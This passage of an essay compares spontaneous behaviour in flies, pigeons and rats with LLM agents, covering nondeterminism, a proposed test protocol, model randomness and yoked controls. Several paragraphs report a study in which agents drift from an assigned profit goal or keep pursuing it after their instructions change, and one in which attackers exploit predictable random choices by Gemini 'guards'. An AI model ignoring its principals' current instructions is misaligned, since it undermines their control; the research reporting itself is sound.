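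*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. This is rare for any one token, but an agent produces thousands of tokens, and one changed token can alter a tool call and everything that follows from it.

Reusing stored calculations can also change an agent's output, even when requests run one at a time. An agent resends its whole transcript at each step, and servers save work by storing their calculations for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero. Repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations when reuse was off. With reuse on, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% with its weights compressed to four bits.

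Repeated runs with reuse switched on also differed from each other, because the server used calculations stored from earlier requests. When the researchers restored the store to its earlier state, the runs repeated exactly. One server command for erasing the store returned a success message but left the contents in place. Clearing an agent's context therefore does not necessarily reset everything that affects its output.

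Numerical differences also matter at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that they shift the token probabilities from which the sampler draws. In the example above, a draw of u = 0.69999 makes the agent read a file, but if rounding lowers the probability of reading to 0.69998, the same draw makes it write a note.

This variation isn't spontaneous in any interesting sense, since it comes from the server and disappears when someone controls the server. It could still contaminate a test. Traffic probably follows the working day, so a hosted agent might show a faint daily rhythm. The rhythm would have a period of exactly 24 hours, which would have been a sign of an outside cue in de Candolle's mimosa.

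### Why the loop is the unit to test

A fly's turn in the white arena changes nothing that it sees, though it may change the fly's nervous system. For an agent the situation is reversed. The weights stay the same from one call to the next, and everything that the agent retains from earlier steps is in the text it receives. Hydari and Iqbal write the cycle as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1}

S_r is the agent's state at round r, including its goal, conversation, memory, tools and surroundings. Y_r is the model's output, A_r is the action the scaffold extracts from it, and O_r is the result of that action. Even if every tool always returns the same result, the model's next input is different because Y_r becomes part of the next state.

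An experimenter therefore cannot give an agent both a constant input and a memory. Clearing the context keeps the input constant but removes the only way for one action to influence another. Keeping the history allows that influence, but the agent's own words then change its input, which means it is in closed loop even when nothing else in its environment changes. Maye and colleagues tested whether earlier events affect later ones, so their tests have to run on the whole loop, where the most an experimenter can do is keep everything constant except what the agent itself adds.

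Everything else has to stay fixed. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by where they enter, and most have a practical remedy.

| Source | What varies | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | The token drawn | Record the seed for every call |
| Server | Token probabilities, slightly | Use calculations that don't depend on batch size, and restore the cache |
| Context assembly | Dates, retrieved notes, the list of tools | Freeze the text |
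| Scaffold | Retries, error messages, time limits | Keep one version and log every intervention |
| Tools and outside world | Search results, files, replies from people | Replay recorded results |

Most of these remedies require running the model on one's own hardware. An evaluator using a hosted model can freeze the context and the tools but has to treat the server as a source of noise.

### A protocol with three conditions

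The following protocol is a proposal. Several studies have run parts of it, but none of those described below combined all three conditions.

The agent has no task and can only read a file, write a note or pause. Each action returns the same short line of text, and the scaffold then calls the model again with a fixed message. Because the scaffold, not the model, starts every action, the protocol can only show which actions occur and in what order. The sampler uses an ordinary temperature and a new, recorded seed for each call.

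In the reset condition, the scaffold restores the starting context before every call. The draws are then independent and have the same probabilities, so the record should look like repeated rolls of a die weighted 70, 20 and 10. If it shows any pattern over time, something is wrong with the equipment. For instance, the scaffold may have reused a seed, or the provider may have replaced the model halfway through.

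In the own-history condition, the agent's outputs and their results accumulate in the context. If the proportions of the actions differ from those in the reset condition, or their order is no longer random, history affects the agent's behaviour. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can also measure the size of this effect. Suppose that half of the histories lead to probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the other half to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19. Overall, the actions still occur in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.16 bits. Once the history is known, the remaining entropy averages 0.91 bits, so history accounts for about a quarter of a bit. This part of the variability also comes from the sampler, because its earlier draws determined which history the agent wrote. Fixing every seed and the arithmetic would remove all variability from the run.

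In the borrowed-history condition, the scaffold swaps the histories of two runs at a chosen step and lets both continue. If the runs use the same model, instructions and settings, each will continue as the other would have done, because the output probabilities depend on the text and not on which run produced it. Any real difference would show that something outside the context affects the agent, such as a memory file that the scaffold failed to swap, a server cache or reasoning text that the provider hides.

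Biologists use a yoked control, a second animal that receives the same events as the first, whatever it does. That animal still has a nervous system shaped by its own past, which the experimenter cannot swap. The analogy fails for identical copies of a model because they have no such private state. A history belongs to one copy only in the sense that a log file records which copy wrote it, so swapping histories between them only checks the equipment. The swap becomes informative about behaviour when the two agents differ in their weights or standing instructions, because it then separates behaviour that depends on the text from behaviour that depends on the agent.

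### How many actions, and which statistics

Maye and colleagues' minimum of 300 events and their 1,000 shuffled copies would suit an agent too. Their measures were designed for intervals between turns, but for a list of actions a simpler one will do, the share of actions that repeat the one before. With proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a random order gives

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

so the agent should repeat itself 54% of the time. Chance moves this figure a little. In a record of 300 actions, about 19 out of 20 shuffled copies would lie between 50% and 58%, so an agent that repeated itself 65% of the time would clearly show order. In a record of 30 actions, the range would run from roughly 40% to 65%, and the same agent could pass as random.

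More actions from a single run are a poor substitute for more runs. In the own-history condition, an early accident can affect everything that follows, so 3,900 actions from one run may reflect a single accident. Thirteen runs of 300 actions would be much better, and would match the 13 flies in each of the 2007 groups. The evaluator should also analyse each run separately before averaging, because pooling runs can give misleading results, as it can with flies.

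The natural measure of the interval between two actions is the number of tokens or calls between them, because the time in seconds mostly reflects how fast the server is. The long-range correlation test and the S-map could use a series of these counts. Forecasts would need long recordings, though, because Maye and colleagues built each forecast from half of a recording and tested it on the other half.

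The retest works well for agents and gives a clearer result than it did in flies. An evaluator can sort runs by the action they favoured, clear their contexts and run them again. Steymans and colleagues found that flies kept part of their preference until the next day. Copies of a model should keep none, and every group should return to a split of 70, 20 and 10. If a preference survives, the agent has stored it somewhere the reset did not clear.

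The evaluator can also stop an agent's run, save the context and draw the next action from it a hundred times, then shuffle the entries in the history and draw another hundred. A change in the action probabilities shows directly that the order of past events affects what the agent does next. This intervention is impossible with a fly, where a statistician can only shuffle the recording afterwards.

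### Which parts have researchers run?

The closest test of the reset and own-history conditions is in *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025). They asked each of eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-405B, the same question 30 times, either in fresh contexts or over 30 turns of one conversation. When they asked GPT-4o for a random choice among four options, its favourite answer came up 77% of the time in fresh contexts and 29% in conversation, close to the 25% expected by chance. When they asked for its opinion, the favourite fell only from 89% to 68%. Strong favourites are common when models are asked for random choices in fresh contexts; *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found them in random numbers from six other models.

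History matters in this experiment, but Vo and colleagues compared only how often each answer occurred, not the order of the answers. A nearly even count could come from fair, independent draws or from an agent that rotates through the options. The share of immediate repeats would distinguish these, since it would be 25% for fair draws and almost zero for rotation. Vo and colleagues interpret the change as the model correcting its own bias, but the model may just be responding to the repeated question, which may suggest that the user wants a different answer.

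History made much less difference in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which interviewed models such as ChatGPT and Grok about themselves, sometimes in the style of a therapy session, and counted recurring themes in their answers. Across 200 sessions, models that saw each question in a fresh context still showed 96.4% of the pattern found with the full history, so most of the behaviour there came from the question and the weights.

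Researchers have also tested something close to the borrowed-history condition. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated fifty agents that exchanged messages on three social platforms without a task. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and differed only in their written personas and accumulated memories. At saved points, the researchers gave copies of agents the memory of a strongly authoritarian agent, or gave that agent the memory of another, and then ran a set of personality tests. Across twenty pairs, changing the memory moved an agent's results about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and changing the persona moved them almost as far.

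Since the weights were identical, swapping both the persona and the entire history should have made the agent behave fully like its donor. The 60% therefore reflects how the effect divides between those two texts, and is not evidence of a self that resisted the change. In a running simulation, agents that had exchanged both memory and conversation behaved like their donors from the next turn, even though they kept their own personas. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, so another donor might give a different figure.

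Alisch and colleagues also ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, which works as a retest. Pairs of agents that formed lasting contacts in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from the agents' general sociability. The agents carried no memories from one run to the next, so these stable preferences probably came from the persona texts. The result comes from only one model and one set of personas.

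When the recipient is a different model, the question becomes how far the text can override the weights. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a series of shopping, travel or search tasks and another finish it. They measured the change in a habit, such as the length of search queries, as

π = (v_{X→Y} − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

where v_X and v_Y are the averages for models X and Y working from their own histories, and v_{X→Y} is the average for Y after taking over from X. A value of 0 means that Y kept its own habit, and 1 that it matched X. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned checking its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did so almost as seldom as the smaller model.

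The history an agent works from can also affect whether it keeps to its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps when they worked from their own history. When they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit.

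Menon and colleagues suspected that an agent's own messages might influence it more than another's. To test this, they let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering switched. The experiment shows that a history can outweigh a changed instruction. It doesn't show that it matters who wrote the history, because there was no borrowed-history condition, in which an agent receives the same 15 steps from another model.

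### Where the protocol would mislead

The format of the text can create order that looks like memory. A language model learns from documents in which lists continue as they began, so a transcript with ten notes in a row makes an eleventh more likely. Choi and colleagues found that models took on fewer of an earlier model's habits when they received a summary of its work instead of the full record. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model taking over a conversation imitated its predecessor's style mainly for one or two turns, though a trace remained at the twelfth. In models that the researchers ran themselves, most of the lasting trace disappeared when the new model first restated the old turns in its own words. An evaluator who finds order should therefore repeat the test with the same history in different wording. If the order disappears, it depended on the wording and not on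 what had happened. A summary is a less precise check because it also leaves out information.

The scaffold can create patterns in an agent's behaviour. Some scaffolds retry failed commands or warn an agent that it is repeating itself, and a warning after every third identical action would produce runs of three. Researchers need the full log to detect this, because a list of actions alone leaves out the warnings.

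Truncation is harder to avoid, because it starts at about the run length that the statistics require. The agents in Alisch and colleagues' simulation had a context of 65,536 tokens, which leaves about 218 tokens for each of 300 actions. When the context is full, a scaffold usually drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. If this happens every 300 actions, the agent's behaviour may change at the same interval, producing a regular cycle that no outside event explains and that looks like the free-running rhythm of a plant in the dark. To check whether truncation causes the cycle, the evaluator can double the context length and see whether the period doubles too.

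A growing context can also produce a slow trend, as tiredness might in a fly. An agent may write fewer notes after 50,000 tokens than after 500, whatever those tokens contain. Researchers can avoid mistaking this trend for memory by shuffling the record only within short blocks, or by adding a comparison run in which neutral filler of the same length replaces the history.

Even a result free of these faults does not show whether an agent has goals. An agent at temperature zero on a controlled server has an entropy of zero, yet it can still buy the most profitable shares at every step and change its purchases when prices change. An agent that chooses among its three actions at random, with equal probability, has the highest possible entropy but need not be pursuing any goal.

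## Can variability itself be learned?

Brembs holds that brains regulate how variable behaviour is. If so, an animal should be able to vary more when variety is rewarded. This is awkward to test because reward usually makes behaviour less varied. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever in one way tends to press it that way again.

### Feeding pigeons for doing something different

In 1982 the psychologist Barry Schwartz concluded that reward could not produce variety. His pigeons pecked two keys, one on the left and one on the right. They earned food for a sequence of eight pecks if it had exactly four on each key and differed from their previous sequence. The birds kept repeating favourite sequences and succeeded on only 36% of trials. Page and Neuringer (1985) noticed that even random pecking would usually fail this task, because only 70 of the 256 possible sequences have four pecks on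 each key. A computer that chose keys at random succeeded on 29% of trials. When Page and Neuringer dropped the requirement for four pecks on each key, pigeons succeeded on more than 90% of trials.

The extra food does not prove that the birds varied more. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) points out that the percentage of different sequences was almost the same with and without the requirement. Page and Neuringer found better evidence using a lag schedule, which rewards a sequence only if it differs from each of a set number of previous sequences, called the lag. When they required more variety by raising the lag from 5 to 25, the pigeons produced a larger percentage of different sequences. At a lag of 50, the percentage was slightly lower.

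Irregular rewards alone can make behaviour more varied, so Page and Neuringer added a yoked control that replayed each bird's own earlier series of food and timeouts, whatever the bird pecked. The birds' sequences became more repetitive, although food came just as often. The birds also learned to repeat one fixed sequence when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds reversed their behaviour.

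Allen Neuringer concluded that variability is a property of operant behaviour that reward can increase or decrease, like the force of a lever press. Neuringer and Jensen add in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* that reward can set particular levels of unpredictability, up to nearly random behaviour. To explain this, Neuringer proposed an inborn random generator that reward activates, though he accepted that nobody could prove it exists.

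Reward can shape the timing of behaviour in the same way. In the 1960s Blough fed pigeons when the interval between two pecks was one they had rarely produced recently. Their intervals came close to the Poisson pattern that Maye and colleagues used as their model of simple noise. An animal can therefore learn to produce a record that looks like noise.

### An explanation without a generator

Nergaard and Holth doubt that reward acts on variability at all. They build on proposals by Machado and Barba that reward and extinction act on many specific responses. Extinction means withholding reward from a response that used to earn it, and it makes behaviour more varied for a while.

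Suppose a pigeon on a lag schedule pecks LLRR and gets food. The food makes LLRR more likely, so the bird repeats it and this time gets nothing. LLRR weakens and other patterns appear, until one of them earns food and is strengthened in turn. The bird keeps changing its behaviour even though each reward only strengthens what it just did. Nergaard and Holth suspect that the responses being strengthened and weakened are often single pecks or pairs of pecks, which experimenters miss because they count whole sequences.

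An experiment by Machado supports this account. He rewarded single pecks and made food more likely on whichever key the pigeon had used less. The birds settled into strict alternation between left and right, which satisfies the rule but is completely predictable, so a random generator would not have produced it. In another experiment, pigeons working with four-peck sequences used repeating patterns to satisfy lags of 1 and 5. They looked random only at a lag of 10, where a repeating pattern would have been long and hard to remember.

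Nergaard and Holth also object to the yoked control. A bird on the replayed schedule can keep pecking the same sequence and still get food occasionally, so no particular response undergoes steady extinction. On the lag schedule, the bird's most recent sequences always undergo extinction. The two conditions therefore differ in extinction as well as in whether variety is rewarded.

Nergaard and Holth's own account has trouble explaining the behaviour of birds that are almost never refused food. A pigeon pecking eight times at random would satisfy a lag of 5 on 98% of trials, and in one of Page and Neuringer's lag 5 sessions the success rate reached 100%. Nergaard and Holth reply that such birds may have found a repeating pattern, as the birds with four-peck sequences did at the same lag. This seems less likely with eight pecks, because the bird would have to repeat a cycle of six different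 sequences, or 48 pecks, rather than 24. Nergaard and Holth also mention Machado's suggestion that pigeons may only be adjusting how often they switch keys, which would vary the sequences as a side effect.

On the other hand, a generator alone cannot explain some of Neuringer's own findings. His rats tended to start the next sequence on the lever where they had just finished if they had been rewarded, and to switch levers after a timeout. So the order of their presses depended partly on what had just happened.

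### What a forced pause changes

The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Morris. Pigeons earned food for four pecks in an order that differed from their last two sequences. When they could peck freely, fewer than 32% of their sequences met this criterion. When the lights went out for two seconds after every peck, about 75% did. There are 16 possible sequences of four pecks, so random pecking would succeed at a rate of

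(15/16)² ≈ 0.88

The freely pecking birds therefore did much worse than chance, and the pause brought them most of the way up to it.

Neuringer's explanation is that memory of earlier responses interferes with random behaviour. During a pause, the last peck loses some of its influence on the next one, so the random generator can determine it instead. As support, he cites experiments in which alcohol disrupted animals' ability to repeat a sequence but had little effect on behaviour that was already variable.

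Nergaard and Holth take this result as a reason to doubt that variability is an ordinary rewarded property. Delaying a reward normally weakens its effect on a response. The pauses put more time between the early pecks and the food, so they should have made the birds worse at the task. Nergaard and Holth suggest instead that the pauses stop the four pecks from joining into a single unit that the bird can repeat.

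A simpler reason may also be that pigeons tend to peck rapidly at one key, and a pause breaks up the burst. This explanation seems to fit rats pressing levers less well, but pauses had a similar effect on them. When Neuringer lengthened the pause from zero to 20 seconds, most of the gain came from the first added second. A rat can presumably remember a lever press for longer than a second, so the interruption itself may matter more than forgetting. Nergaard and Holth say the cause is still unclear.

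### Language models asked for a random number

Neuringer also trained people to choose between two keys so irregularly that their choices passed a set of statistical tests for randomness. After every 100 choices, they saw graphs of their scores, and Neuringer regarded this feedback as reward. But the experimenter also explained how different patterns would affect the scores, so the instructions may account for much of the result. With language models, researchers can test the effects of training and instructions separately.

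A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage often called instruction tuning or alignment. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model Llama-3.1 with four tuned versions, each in two sizes. They asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly. All the models chose 7 most often, but the tuned ones chose it far more often than the base models did, and the version tuned by Meta answered 7 most of the time.

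People also favour 7. In pooled surveys, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose it. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people pick 7 because it looks spontaneous, since it is neither an endpoint nor part of an obvious series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. A model trained on human text could reproduce this preference without any process like the one that causes it in people.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided sampling error by calculating the probability a model gives each number. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of about 3%, close to an even spread, while the tuned version gave it 99.96%. The sampler cannot have caused this change, because these are the model's own probabilities.

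The most likely number differed between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 17 in the base version, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%. Human habits don't explain the whole pattern, because the tuned models avoided multiples of 10 while the base models, which had also learned from human text, did not. Ansari tested fairly small models, the largest with about 8 billion weights.

Larger commercial models also concentrate on a few answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 tasks with equivalent options, repeating each task 50 times. The models were told to choose at random, and step-by-step reasoning was switched off. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum possible entropy, so 0 means the model always gave the same answer and 1 means it chose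 every option equally often. Pigeon researchers use the same calculation and call the result the U value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.068 on tasks with images and 0.111 on text-only tasks.

Those scores are for prompts in English. With Chinese prompts, Claude's score on the image tasks rose to 0.465, while Kimi K2.5's score on the text tasks fell from 0.784 to 0.179. The language of a prompt should not affect a random choice, but these changes were larger than many of the differences between models. Zheng and colleagues call these biases endogenous, but the prompt caused the model to choose, so at most the preference for one option came from the model itself.

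Small changes in wording also matter. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s was off by 25 percentage points on average. When it gave both probabilities, the error could be as small as 12 points. The same model was good at judging whether a series of results came from a coin with a given bias, and much better at this than at producing results with the right bias itself.

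An opponent can exploit a model's predictable choices, as a tentacled snake exploits a fish's C-start. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Against a truly random guard, an attacker who knew the guard's habits would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who always chose the least inspected server would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash.

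Models also leave recognisable patterns in longer lists of numbers. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct. A classifier trained on such lists correctly identified which model had produced a new list 92.72% of the time, compared with about 13% for always guessing the most common model. The frequency of each number helped the classifier more than the order of the numbers did. These patterns are lasting traits, like a fly's preference for light, and they reveal no more about whether a model wants anything than that preference reveals about whether the fly does.

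### Does seeing earlier answers help?

Language models usually spread their answers more evenly when they can see their earlier ones, although Neuringer thinks that memory makes behaviour less random. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number, it answered 7 about 70% of the time in fresh contexts, but gave each number about 10% of the time when it could see its earlier answers.

The improvement is limited for harder tasks. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on sampling from 15 probability distributions, either by giving 1,000 numbers in one response or by giving one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. Ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution with separate calls, while the median model passed for one distribution in 15 with a single response. In the two models tested with lists of different lengths,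 DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, accuracy got worse again beyond 1,000 numbers.

An even spread also doesn't prove randomness, since a model that rotates through its options produces one too. Tuned models show a milder version of this rotation. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers from 0 to 10, the tuned models most often gave ten different numbers. A fair random process would do that about once in 650 lists. Its lists would typically contain three repeats, as the base models' lists did.

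Gu and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemini-2.5-Pro. When it could see all its earlier numbers, their overall spread was close to even, but it tended to jump away from the number it had just given. When it could see only the last number, its answers were heavily biased and alternated between high and low. This alternation resembles that of Machado's pigeons, although the pigeons had learned it through reward and Gemini received none for it during the test.

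So the two findings conflict less than they seem to. For Neuringer, a response is random only if earlier responses don't help to predict it, and by that standard memory makes models' answers less random too. Separate calls to a model are independent, but each answer can be highly predictable because the model has a favourite. Seeing earlier answers makes the favourite less common and makes each answer depend on the ones before it. A score that ignores order, such as the U value, detects only the first change.

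Pigeons and models still differ in how they use what they remember. A pigeon with a perfect memory could have met Morris's criterion every time by rotating three sequences, yet the birds did worst when the least time had passed since their last peck. A model has an exact list of its earlier answers in its context and can choose an answer that isn't on it.

None of these studies rewarded a model for varying its answers, so they are not direct counterparts of Page and Neuringer's work. A closer experiment would train one copy of a model on a lag schedule and give a second copy the same rewards regardless of its answers. To succeed on the schedule, a model that could not see its earlier answers would have to spread its probabilities over many options, while one that could see them could learn to rotate through a few, as pigeons did when the lag was short.

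### Variability and goals

How much an animal or a model varies depends heavily on what it has learned and what it is told or shown. Page and Neuringer's pigeons varied under red lights and repeated themselves under blue ones, though they may have wanted the food equally in both cases. Tuning turned gemma-3-4b's almost even choice into a near certainty, but there was no sign that the model wanted 17 for some purpose.

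The same caution applies to an agent without a task, because neither high nor low variability is evidence for or against a goal of its own. If the agent begins 95 runs out of 100 by tidying the same folder, it may have a goal, or tidying may just be its most probable first action, like the answer 17. If it begins each run differently, it may be exploring, or its training may have left its probabilities more even.

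## How can one tell what started an action?

Variability alone does not show what started an action. Researchers can learn more by attaching a consequence to an animal's unprompted action to see whether the animal changes it, or by recording the brain in the seconds before the action. The origin of a language model agent's action is harder to identify because a program always starts the model.

### Flies that learn about their own turns

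In *Wings of Change*, Ehweiner, Duch and Brembs (2024) tethered flies in an evenly lit arena, much as Maye and colleagues had done, but punished them for trying to turn in one direction. An infrared laser heated a fly's head whenever the fly tried to turn that way, and switched off when it tried to turn the other way. The punished direction was left for some flies and right for others. The arena looked the same throughout, and no light or sound indicated which direction was safe.

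The experiment has nine periods of two minutes each.

| Periods | Laser | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Off | Record the fly's initial preference |
| 3 and 4 | On for one direction | Training |
| 5 | Off | Test |
| 6 and 7 | On for the same direction | Training |
| 8 and 9 | Off | Test |

The result comes from period 8, when turning left and turning right have the same effect again. Ehweiner and colleagues score it with an index:

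PI = (ta − tb) / (ta + tb)

Here ta is the time the fly spends turning in the safe direction, and tb is the time it spends turning in the direction that used to bring heat. A fly that turns in the safe direction for 90 of the 120 seconds scores (90 − 30)/120 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference, and −1 means the fly turned in the formerly heated direction for the whole period.

The meter that records these attempted turns does not show which reading corresponds to flying straight, and a misplaced zero would look like a preference for turning one way. Before training, the researchers therefore rotate stripes around the fly, which makes it turn with them, and set zero halfway between its strongest responses to the left and to the right. They also discard flies that were never heated during training, since these had nothing to learn from. At the end they shine the laser on each fly and discard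 its data if it survives for 15 seconds, because the beam was evidently not aimed properly.

They call this operant self-learning, because the fly learns about its own behaviour and not about a stimulus that goes with it. If the arena instead turned green whenever the fly tried to turn left and blue whenever it tried to turn right, the fly could learn that green means heat and do whatever made the green disappear. Researchers call this world-learning, and it depends on partly different biology. Mendoza, Colomb and colleagues (2014), in *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning*, studied flies with mutations in *FoxP*, a relative of a gene that people need for normal speech. The mutants failed at self-learning but were still capable of world-learning. Colomb and Brembs (2016), in *PKC in motorneurons underlies self-learning, a form of motor learning in Drosophila*, prevented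 self-learning by blocking a family of enzymes in the neurons that drive the muscles. Blocking the same enzymes in several central brain regions had no effect.

Self-learning shows that consequences can change a fly's turns, but it does not show that the turns began inside the fly, because consequences can change reflexes too. Colomb and Brembs compare their experiment to one in which rats, monkeys or people receive a reward only when a spinal reflex is larger, or smaller, than usual. The reflex gradually changes, although a known stimulus triggers it every time.

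Ehweiner and colleagues similarly found that, after training, flies responded more weakly to rotating stripes when the stripes pulled them towards the punished side, even though the training had involved no stripes. This is probably because unprompted turns and turns that follow the stripes share some motor neurons. The evidence that flies turn without an outside trigger therefore still comes from the uniform arena.

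### The yoked control

Heat or shock can change an animal's behaviour without teaching it anything about its own actions, for example by making it sluggish. This is a minor problem in self-learning, because sluggishness should affect left and right turns equally. Walking has no matching opposite movement, so researchers who punish or reward it compare the animal with a yoked partner, which gets the same events regardless of what it does.

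Yoked controls need careful interpretation because being yoked itself affects behaviour. In *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, a "master" fly received electric shocks once it had stood still for a second and could end them by walking. Its yoked partner received identical shocks but had no influence over them. From the fifth minute, the yoked flies were less active than the masters, and they were still less active in a ten-minute test without shocks. The masters were no more active in the test than a third group that had never been shocked, so the difference came from the yoked flies slowing down. Without the third group, the results could have suggested that the masters had learned to keep moving.

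A yoked animal can also learn a connection that does not exist. *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* describes an experiment that heated flies whenever they walked. Some of the yoked flies became much less active too, and the decline was unrelated to how long each had spent in the heat. Perhaps these flies happened to be walking when the heat came on, and learned to walk less.

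Two animals may also differ in how much a shock hurts them. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, avoided this by yoking each mouse to itself. The mice pressed two levers for food, available in turn for five minutes each. On one lever, every eighth press also produced a half-second shock. When the other lever replaced it, the apparatus replayed the same shocks at the same times, whatever the mouse was doing. The mice selectively pressed less on the lever whose presses caused shocks, so the shocks alone do not explain the change. One limitation is that the punished lever always came first in each pair of periods, since the apparatus had to record the shocks before it could replay them.

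### Rats that choose when to stop waiting

To find out what comes before an unprompted action, researchers need an action that animals perform often and at times they choose themselves. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes a task for rats modelled on the marshmallow test for children. A rat puts its nose into a port and hears a tone. If it waits for a second tone, which comes after an unpredictable delay, it can collect a large water reward. It can also leave at any time before the second tone and collect a small one.

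When a rat leaves early, no signal prompts it to leave at that moment, so the timing is spontaneous. The setting still contains stimuli, however. A tone began the trial, the rat has learned where the water is, and it presumably wants some.

Recordings from the secondary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, show groups of neurons passing through a series of firing patterns, each lasting from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. One particular pattern reliably begins before the rat withdraws its nose. The link between patterns and movements held even when the rat was behaving erratically and earning no rewards.

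The patterns occur in a consistent order, but most are short and a few are very long. Mazzucato takes this skewed distribution of durations as a sign that chance is involved. On this account, the network stays in one pattern until random fluctuations push it into the next, and the rat moves when the pattern for leaving begins.

### Accumulated fluctuation or early commitment?

The best-known version of this idea comes from experiments on people. When someone presses a button at a moment of their choosing, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential begins over the motor areas of the brain before the time at which they report deciding to move. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain had already decided when the change began.

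In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the decision comes much later. In their model, a quantity x drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it reaches a threshold. In each small step of time Δt it changes by

Δx = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + noise

I is a constant push towards moving, which represents the task's demand that the person move sooner or later. The term with k is a leak that pulls x back towards zero, more strongly as x rises. The noise is a random amount that can be positive or negative.

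This model produces a readiness potential even though nothing determines the moment of movement in advance. Researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards from there. The signal in every trial therefore ends at the threshold and was usually lower a few seconds earlier, so the average rises smoothly even if the signal fluctuated irregularly in individual trials.

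Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object first that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that the model relies on. They also think that many accounts of the model exaggerate the role of noise. In simulations with the published settings, by the time x reached the threshold of about 0.3, the constant push had contributed an average of 0.7 units and the noise an average of zero, with the leak removing the excess.

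In a later version of the model, the push could do the job by itself. Without noise, x stops rising when the push and the leak are equal:

x = I/k = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.167

The threshold in that version is 0.1256, so without noise x would cross it after the same delay on every trial. The noise explains why the delay varies between trials, but not why the person moves.

Bogler and colleagues then show that a model with no noise during the wait fits the same data. It's called the linear ballistic accumulator, and it draws a starting point and a speed at random when the trial begins. After that it rises in a straight line, so the waiting time is already fixed:

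T = (threshold − start) / speed

Suppose the threshold is 3,000 units away. At speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units per step, the wait lasts 6,000, 3,000 and 2,000 steps. The speeds are evenly spaced, but the slow trial is 3,000 steps longer than the middle one, while the fast trial is only 1,000 steps shorter. A symmetrical spread of speeds therefore produces a skewed spread of waiting times. This weakens the inference from the skewed durations in rats, because skew can arise without chance acting during the wait.

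The ballistic model also reproduces the readiness potential, once its output is scaled to match. Supporters of the noise model had cited as evidence that people responded faster to a click that interrupted their wait if their readiness potential happened to be larger. Both models predict this, since a person nearer the threshold has less far to go.

The rat recordings may favour an earlier commitment. If random fluctuations fix the moment of leaving, brain activity should predict that moment better as it approaches. Bogler and colleagues reanalysed published data on neurons whose activity predicted how long a rat would wait. But most of the times when the activity was predictive fell around the start of the trial or before it. This activity might reflect how long the rat expected to wait for the second tone. Bogler and colleagues don't claim this proves an early decision, and they consider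 the dispute unsettled.

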